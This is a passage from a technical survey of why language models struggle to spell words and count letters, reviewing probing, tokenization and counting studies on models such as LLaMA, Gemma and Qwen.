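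The two studies differ in several other ways:

- **Data split.** The GPT-J score includes the tokens used to train the probes, while the newer study tested its probes on held-out tokens. Overfitting probably explains only a little of the 98.7%, though.
- **Token set.** The GPT-J set included tokens of every length, with and without capitals and leading spaces. "Peace" and "peace" could therefore both teach the probe about p. The newer study used only one form of each word and no short tokens, and Kaushal and Mahowald found that letters were easier to detect in GPT-J's short tokens.
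- **Model.** GPT-J may simply arrange first letters more linearly in its embeddings. Linear first-letter probes also worked on Gemma-2-2B, but they read hidden states, where the first layers could already have reorganised the information.
- **Probe training.** A linear probe can fail because its training settings do not suit the scale of the vectors, even if a good linear solution exists.

The footnote is weak evidence because it gives no score, while the GPT-J result is unlikely to be overfitting. The safest conclusion is that a linear probe can read first letters from GPT-J's embeddings, but that this may not hold for newer models. Training both kinds of probe on both models, with the same tokens and split, would settle the question.

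### The breakthrough layer

Hiraoka and Inui then trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from every layer. Each probe reads the hidden state at the position just before the letter it predicts. For the third letter of "token", the text consists of the three examples, the word, the colon and the letters "t o", and the probe should predict "k" from the hidden state at "o".

In every model except Amber, accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose again until the probes were almost perfect at all five positions. The second rise included a sharp jump, called the breakthrough, at the layer where average accuracy for the second and later letters improved most over the previous layer. It came about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B, while Amber's rise was smaller. Separating the letters with slashes instead of spaces gave a clearer jump at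 about the same layer.

In LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, accuracy also dipped between the embedding and the first layer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the first layer may disrupt the letter information, but a change in the probe's input position seems a more likely cause. The embedding probe uses the word's own vector, whereas the layer probes use the vector at the colon or the latest letter. After one layer, little information about the word may have reached that position.

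The breakthrough marks the layer at which the next letter becomes readable at the position that has to output it. The full spelling may have been available at the word's own position many layers earlier. If so, the breakthrough would show the model moving the spelling to the output position rather than computing it.

### Guessing from the letters already written

A more serious problem with the layer probes is that the text already contains "l a n g" by the time the probe has to predict the fifth letter of "language". A hidden state could predict u from those four letters and general knowledge of English spelling, as a character-level language model would, without any information about the token. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the final layers may act like such a model, but they report no test of how well the earlier letters alone predict the next one.

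Earlier letters help the model more at later positions. LLaMA3-8B's 19,724 test tokens average about 760 for each possible first letter, but often only a few share the same first four letters, and many of those also share the fifth. The embedding probe doesn't get this help because its only input is the token's vector. Its accuracy therefore falls behind the model's at later positions partly because it lacks the earlier letters, not only because the model retrieves spelling from upper layers.

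But guessing cannot explain the models' actual spelling. If LLaMA3-8B ignored the target token, it would start every word with the same letter after the same three examples. It spelled 94.4% of tokens completely correctly, so the upper layers must have information from the token. It remains unclear how to interpret the probes' partial success in earlier layers and exactly where the breakthrough occurs. Some of the jump could come from the model starting to use the earlier letters.

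Three controls would help separate guessing from knowledge of the token.

| Control | Result if the probe relies on guessing | Result if it reads the token's spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next letter from the earlier letters alone | About as accurate as the layer probe | Less accurate than the layer probe |
| Compare "contact" and "control" after "c o n t" | The same prediction for both words | a for "contact", r for "control" |
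| Probe the word's own position, before any letters | No information about later letters | Later letters are readable |

The third control works because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the word's position cannot depend on letters written after it. This control would also show whether the spelling is complete before the breakthrough.

Activation patching, or copying a hidden state from one run into another, could then test whether the model uses the information. Suppose the model is spelling "contact" and has written "c o n t". A researcher replaces the hidden state at the word's position with the one from a run on "control". If the model has not yet retrieved the next letter from that position, its answer should change from a to r. Patching at a later layer should have little effect, because the information has already moved. The layer where the effect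 disappears would be a better measure of when the model retrieves the letter than probe accuracy.

The first letter can't be guessed from earlier letters because only the colon precedes it. Hiraoka and Inui left it out when they calculated the breakthrough, but the upper-layer probes identified it almost perfectly too, so at least for that letter, their success must come from the token.

### Knowledge neurons and attention

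Hiraoka and Inui used two further methods to investigate the breakthrough. The first looks for individual neurons that contribute to the right letter. Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately, and a neuron is one unit of that network. They gave each neuron the score

score = (a ÷ 20) × the sum of P′(ka ÷ 20) for k = 1 to 20,

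where a is the neuron's actual activation and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right letter changes with the activation. In effect, the method turns the neuron up from zero in 20 steps and adds up the changes. The score approximates how much more probable the right letter is with the neuron active than with it switched off.

For each letter position, they ranked the neurons on 1,000 tokens and called a neuron a knowledge neuron if it was in the top 1% for at least 75% of them. These neurons were concentrated in the middle layers and near the end. The middle peak roughly matched the breakthrough and was most prominent for the first letter, while the neurons for later letters were mostly near the end. The first letter also had the most neurons of its own.

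Despite their name, these neurons are unlikely to store the spellings of particular words. A neuron that matters only for "token" could not rank in the top 1% for 750 different tokens. The selection favours neurons that help with nearly every word, for example by making the model output a single letter. The analysis is therefore better evidence of where the model carries out the spelling task than of where it stores the spellings.

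In LLaMA3-8B, switching off the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced spelling accuracy only modestly, while switching off those for the third, fourth or fifth reduced it more. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that the model gets early letters from the embedding and predicts later ones from context. The result is causal evidence that the model uses these neurons, but without a comparison with 100 other neurons from the same layers, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is specific to spelling. Some of it could come from damage to a general ability to continue a sequence of letters.

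The second method measures attention, the mechanism that lets each position take in information from earlier ones, with weights that determine how much comes from each. Hiraoka and Inui averaged the weights on the target word over 1,000 correctly spelled tokens and all of a layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. In three of the four models, all but Amber, the layer with the most attention to the word was the breakthrough layer.

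With around thirty layers in each model, three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They support the idea that the breakthrough occurs when the model retrieves information from the word, which it would not need to do if it were guessing from earlier letters. But attention weights show only where information could flow. Blocking attention to the word at that layer would test whether spelling depends on it.

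### Amber's first letters

Amber's results are the clearest reason not to assume that a model lacks spelling knowledge when a probe can't find it in the embeddings. The probe often failed to find the first letter in Amber's embeddings, yet the model wrote that letter correctly more than 94% of the time, with no earlier letters to guess from. Information about the first letter must therefore be somewhere in the model.

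This is possible if the embedding only identifies the token and later layers retrieve its letters. A probe trained on some tokens cannot retrieve the letters of new ones, because it has never learned their spellings.

Amber's embeddings may also contain more than the probe found, because its probes had only about 5,500 training tokens, compared with at least 17,000 for the other models. Hiraoka and Inui doubt that this matters, since Amber's layer probes worked reasonably well with the same number. But the letter is probably much easier to read from the upper layers, which are preparing to output it, than from an embedding, so their argument is not decisive.

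### Which parts of words models recognise

Hiraoka and Inui's probes stop at the fifth letter, so they do not test the ends of longer words. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) used a different method that covers whole words. They trained four small Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a string of one to six letters occurs in a word. Marks in the question showed whether the string was supposed to be at the start or end of the word.

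The training used 5,264 questions about 200 words, enough to teach the task but too few to teach many spellings. The test had more than 1.2 million questions about other words. The results leave out questions that a model could answer by matching tokens, such as whether "ously" is in "consciously" when the tokenizer makes "ously" a separate token. The table gives the largest model's F1 scores on words without prefixes or suffixes. Guessing would score about 0.5 on these words.

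| Place in the word | One letter | Three letters | Six letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Middle | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| End | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The model recognised beginnings best and middles worst, so its knowledge of a word's spelling doesn't simply fade from left to right. The high scores for longer beginnings are weak evidence that it knows more than the first letter, because the false strings came from random words and most had the wrong first letter. If 6% shared the right one, a model that checked only the first letter would be right about 97% of the time. Longer false strings are also generally easier to reject, because a single mismatch is enough.

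Models did better when the string was a meaningful part of the word. For four-letter strings in the middle of words with prefixes or suffixes, the largest model scored 0.91 on roots and 0.78 on other strings. Suffixes had a smaller advantage and prefixes essentially none. Roots may be easier because their meanings are related to the word's meaning, as with "sign" in "signature", so the root score is weaker evidence of letter knowledge than the score for meaningless strings.

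To check that the 200 words had not taught the models to spell, Ciaccio and colleagues gave the same training to untrained models and early versions saved during pretraining. These did no better than a trivial baseline. Performance began to rise only after somewhere between 64 million and 1 billion tokens of pretraining, and endings improved before beginnings. The ability therefore depends on what the models learned from ordinary text, though the extra training may have given them a new way to use it.

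GPT-J failed on yes-or-no questions by answering Y to almost everything, but it is larger than all four Pythia models and learned from the same text collection. A little training on the question might therefore have been enough for it to use letter information that its prompted answers did not reflect.

Ciaccio and colleagues found that scores for recognising the meaningful parts of words were lowest for common words, most of which are single tokens, and highest for rare words that the tokenizer splits into several. Across 50 groups of words sorted by frequency, the correlation between average token count and score ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the model. Splitting a word may make its parts easier to recognise, but rarity may also help, since Kaushal and Mahowald found letters slightly easier to detect in rare tokens, with no splitting involved. Separating the two effects would require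 testing the same words split into tokens in different ways.

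## Giving the same model the letters as separate tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a given word in only one way, but the model can accept others. Vocabularies contain single letters as well as longer tokens, so "cat" can reach a model as one token or as c, a and t. Anyone who runs an open model can bypass the tokenizer and supply the token numbers directly, which changes the segmentation without changing the text. Uzan and Pinter could not compare different segmentations of the same word, because every model in their benchmark received each word in its usual tokens.

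### What each outcome would mean

Suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" once from the usual tokens and once from ten single-letter tokens. Each count can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Right with separate letters | Wrong with separate letters |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with usual tokens** | The model gets what it needs from the tokens and can count | The unfamiliar segmentation causes the error |
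| **Wrong with usual tokens** | The fault lies in recovering letters from tokens | The fault lies in counting or output, or the unfamiliar segmentation causes an error of its own |

Only the lower left cell supports blaming tokenization, and even that result doesn't show that the model has no representation of the letters in its usual tokens. If "berry" arrives as b, e, r, r and y, the model can compare each token with the r in the question without any information about how the token "berry" is spelled. Separate letters would equally help a model whose vectors contain nothing about that spelling and a model that has the spelling in a form its counting procedure cannot use.

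The lower right cell is ambiguous because models rarely see ordinary words as rows of single-letter tokens during training. The change in accuracy therefore combines two effects:

change in accuracy = gain from visible letters − loss from unfamiliar segmentation.

A change of zero could mean that neither effect exists or that they cancel out.

### A test that found no benefit

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested popular explanations of the strawberry error, starting with tokenization. They drew 500 words at random from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, and asked nine chat models how many times a given letter occurs in each word. GPT-4o answered 82.4% correctly. The other models, which have 7 to 16 billion parameters, answered between 27.2% and 60.8% correctly. In three other tasks, the models had to give a word's length, count its different letters, and say whether it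 contains a given string.

Xu and Ma then split the queried word into single-letter tokens and tokenized the rest of the prompt as usual. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They also tried 13 changes to the text itself. Three put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and the other ten altered the word, for example by shuffling or deleting letters. None of the 13 improved letter counting in every model, but a change that helped eight models out of nine would also fail that standard. Most of the ten alterations are also weak evidence about segmentation, because an altered word such as "straberry" still reaches the model as subword tokens.

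They conclude from these results that subword tokenization does not cause the failures. Forcing the segmentation is a proper test of this, but their questions were poorly suited to detecting a benefit. They picked the target letter at random from the letters in the word, and it occurred only 1.22 times on average. Since it always occurred at least once, at most 22% of the questions had an answer above one, and a program that always answered "1" would have scored at least 78%. GPT-4o scored barely above that, and the other eight models scored far below it.

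Llama 3, for example, scored 34.6%, so at least 43% of all its answers miscounted a letter that occurs only once. It answered that "confusable" has two a's. A model that encodes which letters a token contains but not their repeats would not make this mistake. Llama 3 may instead be biased toward certain numbers, perhaps because "How many a's" suggests more than one, and splitting the word into letters would not necessarily remove that bias.

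The wording of the question also had a large effect. Llama 3 scored 24.6% when asked how many of a letter "can be found in" the word and 55.4% when asked "Can you count the number of" them. Many of its wrong answers therefore did not come from missing letter information, because the words and their tokens were the same under both wordings. Xu and Ma nonetheless conclude that phrasing is not responsible for the failures, since no wording helped consistently across models and tasks. Even so, a single wording is an unreliable baseline for measuring the effect of segmentation.

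### A test that found a benefit

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did find an improvement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later version of the Llama model that Xu and Ma tested. Each of the 1,001 questions in their counting task asked about the most common letter in a string of 5 to 10 characters that was a single token in Llama's vocabulary. Three other tasks also seemed likely to benefit from a different segmentation.

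| Task | Questions | Usual tokens | Changed segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter | 1,001 | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 3,594 | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 4,800 | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 1,000 | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In the first three tasks, the model received the input as single characters. It answered 70 more counting questions correctly, or about 3.4 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

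The arithmetic task involved regrouping digits rather than separating them. Llama's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Splitting from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, so the thousands and millions in one number line up with those in another. Accuracy nearly doubled with this grouping, although most tokens still held three digits. Segmentation can therefore affect how easily a model uses information without making individual characters more visible.

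The acronym task asked for five words whose first letters form a random string such as "isman". Splitting that string into separate letter tokens helps only with reading it. Llama still wrote its answer in ordinary tokens, so it needed information about the first letter of each word it wrote.

The gain on code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that character tokens make spelling cues more accessible, but choosing between four descriptions of a program depends very little on spelling. The same model lost between 5 and 24 points on 11 other multiple-choice benchmarks when it received character tokens. If character tokens can add 14 points on a code task for unknown reasons, some of the 7-point gain in counting may also have causes other than visible letters.

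Separating the letters reduced the share of wrong answers from 33.5% to 26.5%, a net drop of about a fifth. These totals are not enough to fill in the table of outcomes. The lower left cell, for questions the model got wrong at first and right with separate letters, could hold as few as 7% of the questions, if no answer got worse, or as many as 33.5%, if separate letters corrected every earlier error and caused new ones elsewhere. Comparing the answers question by question would give the exact figure.

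Separate letters also did not help Llama with spelling tasks in general. Its score on CUTE, the benchmark by Edman and colleagues, fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. The whole-word tasks in CUTE may account for much of the drop, but Zheng and colleagues report only the overall score.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of questions is probably the main reason. Asking about the most common letter produces many questions whose answer is two or more. Fu and colleagues found that models made most of their errors on repeated letters, although they attributed the errors to counting itself. A model that misses repeated letters inside a token could do better on such questions if it saw each letter separately. Xu and Ma mostly asked about letters that occur once.

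The studies also used different words. Zheng and colleagues used strings that are normally single tokens, so splitting them into letters made the largest possible change, from one token to as many as ten. Xu and Ma used random dictionary words averaging about nine letters. Many of these probably already reach a model as several tokens, so splitting them further changes less.

Another difference is that Xu and Ma split only the queried word, whereas Zheng and colleagues split the whole input into characters. One oddly cut word in an otherwise normal sentence may look like a typing error. Splitting the whole prompt treats every word alike, but it also makes the question harder to read, so it is unclear which method disadvantages the model more.

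Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, cannot alone explain the disagreement, because both studies used instruction-tuned models. But such models vary widely in how well they handle unusual segmentation, and Zheng and colleagues measured counting in only one. We don't know whether the gain they found would appear in the other models that Xu and Ma tested.

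Both studies took the last number in the response as the answer, and Xu and Ma also accepted numbers written as words. A model therefore did not have to answer in a single forward pass and could spell out the word first. Spelling it out would give the model separate letters to read in both conditions, which would shrink any difference between them. The two prompts may have encouraged spelling out to different degrees.

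Running both sets of questions on both versions of Llama, with the same wording and splitting method, would show which of these differences matter. For now, the two studies support only the conclusion that separate letters can help with repeated letters in single-token words but don't reliably help models count letters.

### The cost of unfamiliar segmentation

Llama-3.1-8B can lose more from unfamiliar segmentation than it gains from having the letters as separate tokens. When Zheng and colleagues gave it character tokens, it kept on average 79.4% of its usual score across 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and language. Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. Random segmentations, which cut words into pieces of various sizes, did less damage (Llama kept 87.7%), and accuracy generally declined as the pieces got smaller.

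#### Words that look misspelled

They also tested how Llama handles words split into single letters. The instruction-tuned version succeeded 92.0% of the time when asked to repeat such a word and correct any typing errors. In a second test, it was given a misspelled word in its usual tokens and a correctly spelled word split into characters, and had to choose the misspelled one. It chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Llama can therefore identify the word but can hardly distinguish an unusual segmentation from a spelling mistake.

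If splitting "strawberry" into separate letters makes the model process the correct spelling as a misspelling, the model may count the letters of the word it infers was intended, or miscount those in the input. A wrong answer in a letter-counting experiment could then come from the segmentation, even if the model counts well under normal conditions.

The problem is worse in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The base version of Llama repeated words equally well (90.8%), but when base models answered requests in character tokens, they wrote garbled text such as "haviin" and "hoome". Zheng and colleagues think the models were imitating perceived mistakes in the prompt, and found that models learn to answer fluently when training presents the request and the response as separate turns. A base model's failure to count separate letters is therefore especially weak evidence that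 it cannot count.

#### Evidence from other languages

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) measured how much non-canonical tokenization lowers scores on six tasks in 27 languages. None of the tasks involved letter counting. With character tokens, average scores fell by 41% for Llama-3.1-8B, 21% for Gemma-3-12B and 16% for Qwen3-8B, relative to each model's usual score. With random segmentations, they fell by 24%, 10% and 11%, respectively.

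Some of the accuracy loss could come from the length of the input, because character tokens make it several times longer. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a test of school science questions using unusual segmentations with nearly the same number of tokens as the standard one. They report that most of the loss remained. This was true in Hungarian, where accuracy fell from 78.9% to about 71% to 73%, but not in English, where it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9%. A segmentation of nearly the same length may also leave most words intact, so the small loss in English does not prove that length was the cause.

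Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Bengali and Telugu from their main comparison, but the results for these languages suggest that small tokens do less harm to a model that has learned the language from them. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts both languages almost into single characters. When it switched fully to character tokens, Qwen lost 4.7 points in Bengali and 0.7 in Telugu on the science questions. Gemma, whose tokenizer normally uses larger pieces for these languages, lost 18.7 and 8.9 points. Part of this difference is expected, since the segmentation barely changed for Qwen.

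If unfamiliarity is the problem, extra training on unusual segmentations should reduce it. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each in up to 30 different segmentations. Its average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2% with character tokens, but it also rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokens, so the gap stayed at about 12 to 13 points. Much more training might have worked, but short fine-tuning like this doesn't seem to be an easy way to remove the confound.

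#### Models that put the word back together

A model can also turn separate letters back into a word. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models science and common-sense questions split into character tokens. At each letter's position, they compared the hidden state with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and listed the five best matches. They then calculated what share of the text's usual tokens appeared anywhere in these lists.

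In the best layer, the share of words recovered was about 96% for Gemma-2-9B, 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56% to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the set of questions. With character tokens, Gemma and Qwen lost between 2 and 9 points of accuracy, and Llama lost over 30. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far fewer points, so the share of words recovered doesn't by itself predict the loss in accuracy.

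To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states at the positions of its letters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from an early layer onward, but hardly at all when they started at a late one. In a separate experiment, they stopped letters of the same word from attending to each other in the early layers. The models then recovered fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly. At least for these questions, the models seem to rebuild words early and rely on them.

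Xu and Ma also found that models could judge the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter messages almost as well from separate characters as from normal text. They took this as evidence of character-level reasoning, but it is more plausible that the models recovered the words. A model that rebuilds "terrible" from its letters can classify a review as negative without using the letters for anything else.

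Word recovery would make the table of outcomes harder to interpret for letter counting. A model given s, t, r, a, w and so on could count the r tokens directly. But if it rebuilds "strawberry" first and answers from the rebuilt word, it faces the same difficulty as with the usual tokens and may give the same wrong answer. That failure would fall in the lower right cell, which suggests a problem with counting, even though the model had actually failed to recover letters from a word. Yang and colleagues did not test counting, so whether this happens is unknown. Removing the rebuilt word while a model counts separate letters would help answer the question. If accuracy rose, the rebuilt word had been interfering with the count.

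A simpler control would split words into unfamiliar pieces that still contain several letters, such as "stra", "wb" and "erry". If a model counted better from single letters than from these pieces, the likely reason would be its access to the individual letters. Zheng and colleagues report a similar comparison on CUTE, where Llama lost 11.1 points with random segmentations and 15.3 with single characters. Exposing every letter therefore gave no overall advantage, though CUTE also includes whole-word tasks, which may hide a gain on the letter tasks.

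### Separate letters and written steps

Another way to avoid unfamiliar segmentation is to write the letters in a format that the tokenizer separates. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, did this with random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string with nothing between the letters, with spaces, with commas and spaces, and as a list of quoted letters, as in program code. When nothing separates the letters, the tokenizer usually joins two to four of them into one token. Spaces and commas put the letters in different tokens, but a letter often shares its token with the space before it. In the quoted list, each letter is its own token.

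OpenAI's GPT-4o mini counted the a's in 1,000 strings per length range. It either answered at once or wrote a running count after each letter.

| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
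| Quoted list | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For the longer strings, separating the letters hardly mattered when the model answered at once. It scored 7.9% with the quoted list and 6.4% with the plain string, not much above the 3% to 4% that Zhang and colleagues estimate for guessing, so these results belong mainly in the lower right cell of the table of outcomes. Having the same model write out its steps for the same letter sequences raised the score with the list to 56.1%, which moved more than half the questions to the lower left cell. The score with the plain string fell to 2.0%.

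This helps reconcile the view that counting is the main problem with the view that tokenization is. A model that answers without writing out steps may be unable to count 35 items in any form, in which case separating the letters helps little. When the model writes out steps, it no longer has that limit, and recovering letters from tokens becomes the main obstacle. Both obstacles matter at 10 to 20 letters, because the quoted list raised accuracy by about 20 points without written steps and by about 50 with them.

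One of their transcripts shows the second obstacle. The model had to count the a's in "bbaabbbabbbbbaaabbbb", which has 20 letters and six a's. It went through the string letter by letter but listed only 17 letters, with two a's near the end where the string has three. It counted the a's in its list correctly, so its answer of five was wrong only because it had made mistakes in spelling out the tokens. In the longest plain strings, all of the model's errors when counting a's were undercounts, as one would expect if it tended to drop letters in this way.

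Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of "token awareness", meaning that the model does not know properties of a token such as how many r's it contains. The experiment does not establish this, because the quoted list would also help a model that has this information but fails to retrieve it while spelling.

The comparison is also less controlled than changing the token numbers directly, because it changes the text. Zhang and colleagues say the format does not alter the task's difficulty, but the quotation marks and commas also show where each item starts and ends, which could help a model keep track of its position. Random strings probably exaggerate the effect as well. Training text often spells out common words but seldom a token like "abaa", so the model has had less opportunity to learn that token's letters.

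Results from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that the obstacle varies between models. With written steps, it counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of the plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, compared with 2.0% for GPT-4o mini. The comma format raised Claude's accuracy to 91.4%. Accuracy was slightly lower with the quoted list, at 87.3%, possibly because that format made the written steps much longer. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on arithmetic and symbolic tasks, reports that GPT-4o mini outperformed o1, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when given suitable formats.

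GPT-4o mini still made many errors when it received the letters as separate tokens and wrote out its steps. On quoted lists of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, it counted the z's correctly 61.6% of the time and the e's 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters are harder to match because their embeddings carry more unrelated information. Every letter in these lists was its own token, so the errors cannot come from a failure to recover letters from longer tokens.

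## Counting that does not depend on which letters a token contains

GPT-4o mini's errors on separated letters suggest that counting itself is difficult. Several studies have since isolated counting by using lists of whole words or repeated symbols. The model receives each item separately, so errors cannot come from letters hidden inside a token. A study of line breaking examines the reverse case, where a model needs to know how many characters its tokens contain but not which ones.

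### Counting ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. With spaces between the words, the list was ten tokens long for every model. The models had to reply with only a number. Repeated runs gave identical answers because the models always output their most probable token. In a second test, "banana" replaced one "apple", so the right answer was nine.

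| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Some models' answers depended on the separator, the wording of the question or the item being repeated, none of which affects how many items there are. Three of the models failed to count ten identical words. Separating the words with commas corrected two of them, although the same paper later reports a test in which no separator helped Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B also answered correctly under two of five wordings of the question. Llama-3.2-1B counted ten 1s or ten 0s correctly but answered 8 for every word and letter that Venkatesh tried.

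All five models failed when the list included a banana. This test is closer to counting the r's in "strawberry", where other letters come between them. Qwen2.5-3B's answer of 10 matches a count of every item. But it answered 0 for a list of bananas and 1 for a list with a single apple, so it did not ignore the question altogether.

### Whether the right count fails to reach the output

Venkatesh also trained linear probes to predict the number of apples from the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The 13 prompts had 3 to 15 apples each, and each probe was tested on a prompt left out of its training. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) In all three failing models, R² was about 0.95 or higher at the layer where the model settled on its wrong answer.

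Venkatesh used the logit lens to find that layer. This method applies the model's output layer to a middle layer to show which answer the model favours there. The wrong answer became the favoured one between 86% and 93% of the way through the network, and in each case a feed-forward network introduced it. Venkatesh calls this a routing failure, meaning that the model has the right count but a later computation keeps it from reaching the output.

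Switching off the suspected feed-forward network changed some answers but never corrected a wrong one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the answer for ten apples was still 8. For 12 and 15 apples it changed from 8 to 16, and for eight apples, which the model had counted correctly, it changed to 7.

Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence. Venkatesh replaced the output of its suspected network with the average output for lists of ten different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers follow the true count too closely to result from a constant push towards one number, so an approximate count must still have been available near the output.

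The logit lens suggests that the count was already only approximate before the final change. In Llama-3.2-3B, the favoured answer entering the suspected network was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. For ten apples, the smaller model's network therefore replaced one wrong answer with another rather than overwriting a correct one.

The probe results are also less conclusive than they look. Each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detects the position of the last token would predict the number of apples perfectly. Even if a probe does read a count, the model may not use that count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, 2026) trained linear probes to predict how many records a model had passed in a long text. R² was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B. But when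 the researchers shifted the models' hidden states along directions found in this way, the answers did not reliably rise or fall as intended.

A routing failure is therefore a reasonable explanation for the counting errors of Llama-3.2-3B, where an intervention brought the answers close to the true count. For Llama-3.2-1B, the evidence for a routing failure comes mostly from a probe that could be detecting position.

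### Different models make different errors

If all models miscounted for the same reason, they should make similar errors. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one or several other languages, or random strings of consonants and digits. The table shows the typical error and the accuracy on two kinds of list. The last column shows what share of the wrong answers on common words were too low.

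| Model | Typical error | Common words | Random strings | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Even number for an odd count | 70% | 92% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Even number for an odd count | 45% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Even number for an odd count | 58% | 77% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Even number for an odd count | 38% | 46% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Weaker form of the same | 86% | 93% | 11% |
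| OLMo-2-32B | A few mid-sized numbers | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Counts too low | 43% | 54% | 99% |

The preference for even numbers can be extreme. In one set with 20 lists of each length, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only one list of 11. It did better on lists of 12 than on lists of 11, so gradually losing track of longer lists would not explain this pattern.

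The categories overlap, since OLMo's wrong answers were also nearly always too low, and models from the same family can fall into different categories. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gives the same mid-sized number for longer lists, unlike the larger Gemma.

When they were wrong, five of the seven models mostly undercounted. Fu and colleagues found the same tendency in letter counting, where it could mean that models lose repeated letters inside a token. But the lists here contain whole words, so models can also undercount without losing any letters. This makes low letter counts weaker evidence that models lose repeated letters.

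Every model did better at counting random strings than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each string took about four times as many tokens. Splitting items into more tokens therefore did not make them harder to count, though Ait Hou and colleagues caution that random strings are also easier to tell apart. Because the models counted whole items, the result provides little evidence about counting letters within tokens.

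When the models were wrong, a linear probe still gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes used lists of common words, and longer lists again have more tokens, so position could also have helped the probes.

Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the even-number errors by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward network by -0.5. This corrected about 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, which makes the same kind of error. In a wider test on Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Two models with the same pattern of wrong answers may therefore need different fixes, and a fault found in small Llama models may not exist in other models.

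Having the models list the items before answering was a much simpler change, and it worked for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B were then right 97% to 100% of the time. They could count these lists, but not reliably when they had to answer at once.

### Counting one symbol until the model fails

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far models can count. They gave a model a row of identical symbols, normally the letter a followed each time by a comma and a space, and lengthened the row until the model failed. They call the resulting limit Stable Counting Capacity. They also checked how each tokenizer split the rows.

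In the first version, from May 2026, Dai and Fan tested 126 models. For each target length L they drew 16 lengths within 20% of it and computed

error = average of |answer − true count| ÷ L.

A model passed if its error was below 5%. At a target of 100, it could be off by nearly five items on average and still pass, so this score measured close estimation more than exact counting. The revised version covers 205 models and looks for the length at which a model's answers go from mostly exact to mostly wrong. Dai and Fan also rescanned ten models five times each to see how stable the scores were.

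| Model | Counting capacity | Range in five rescans |
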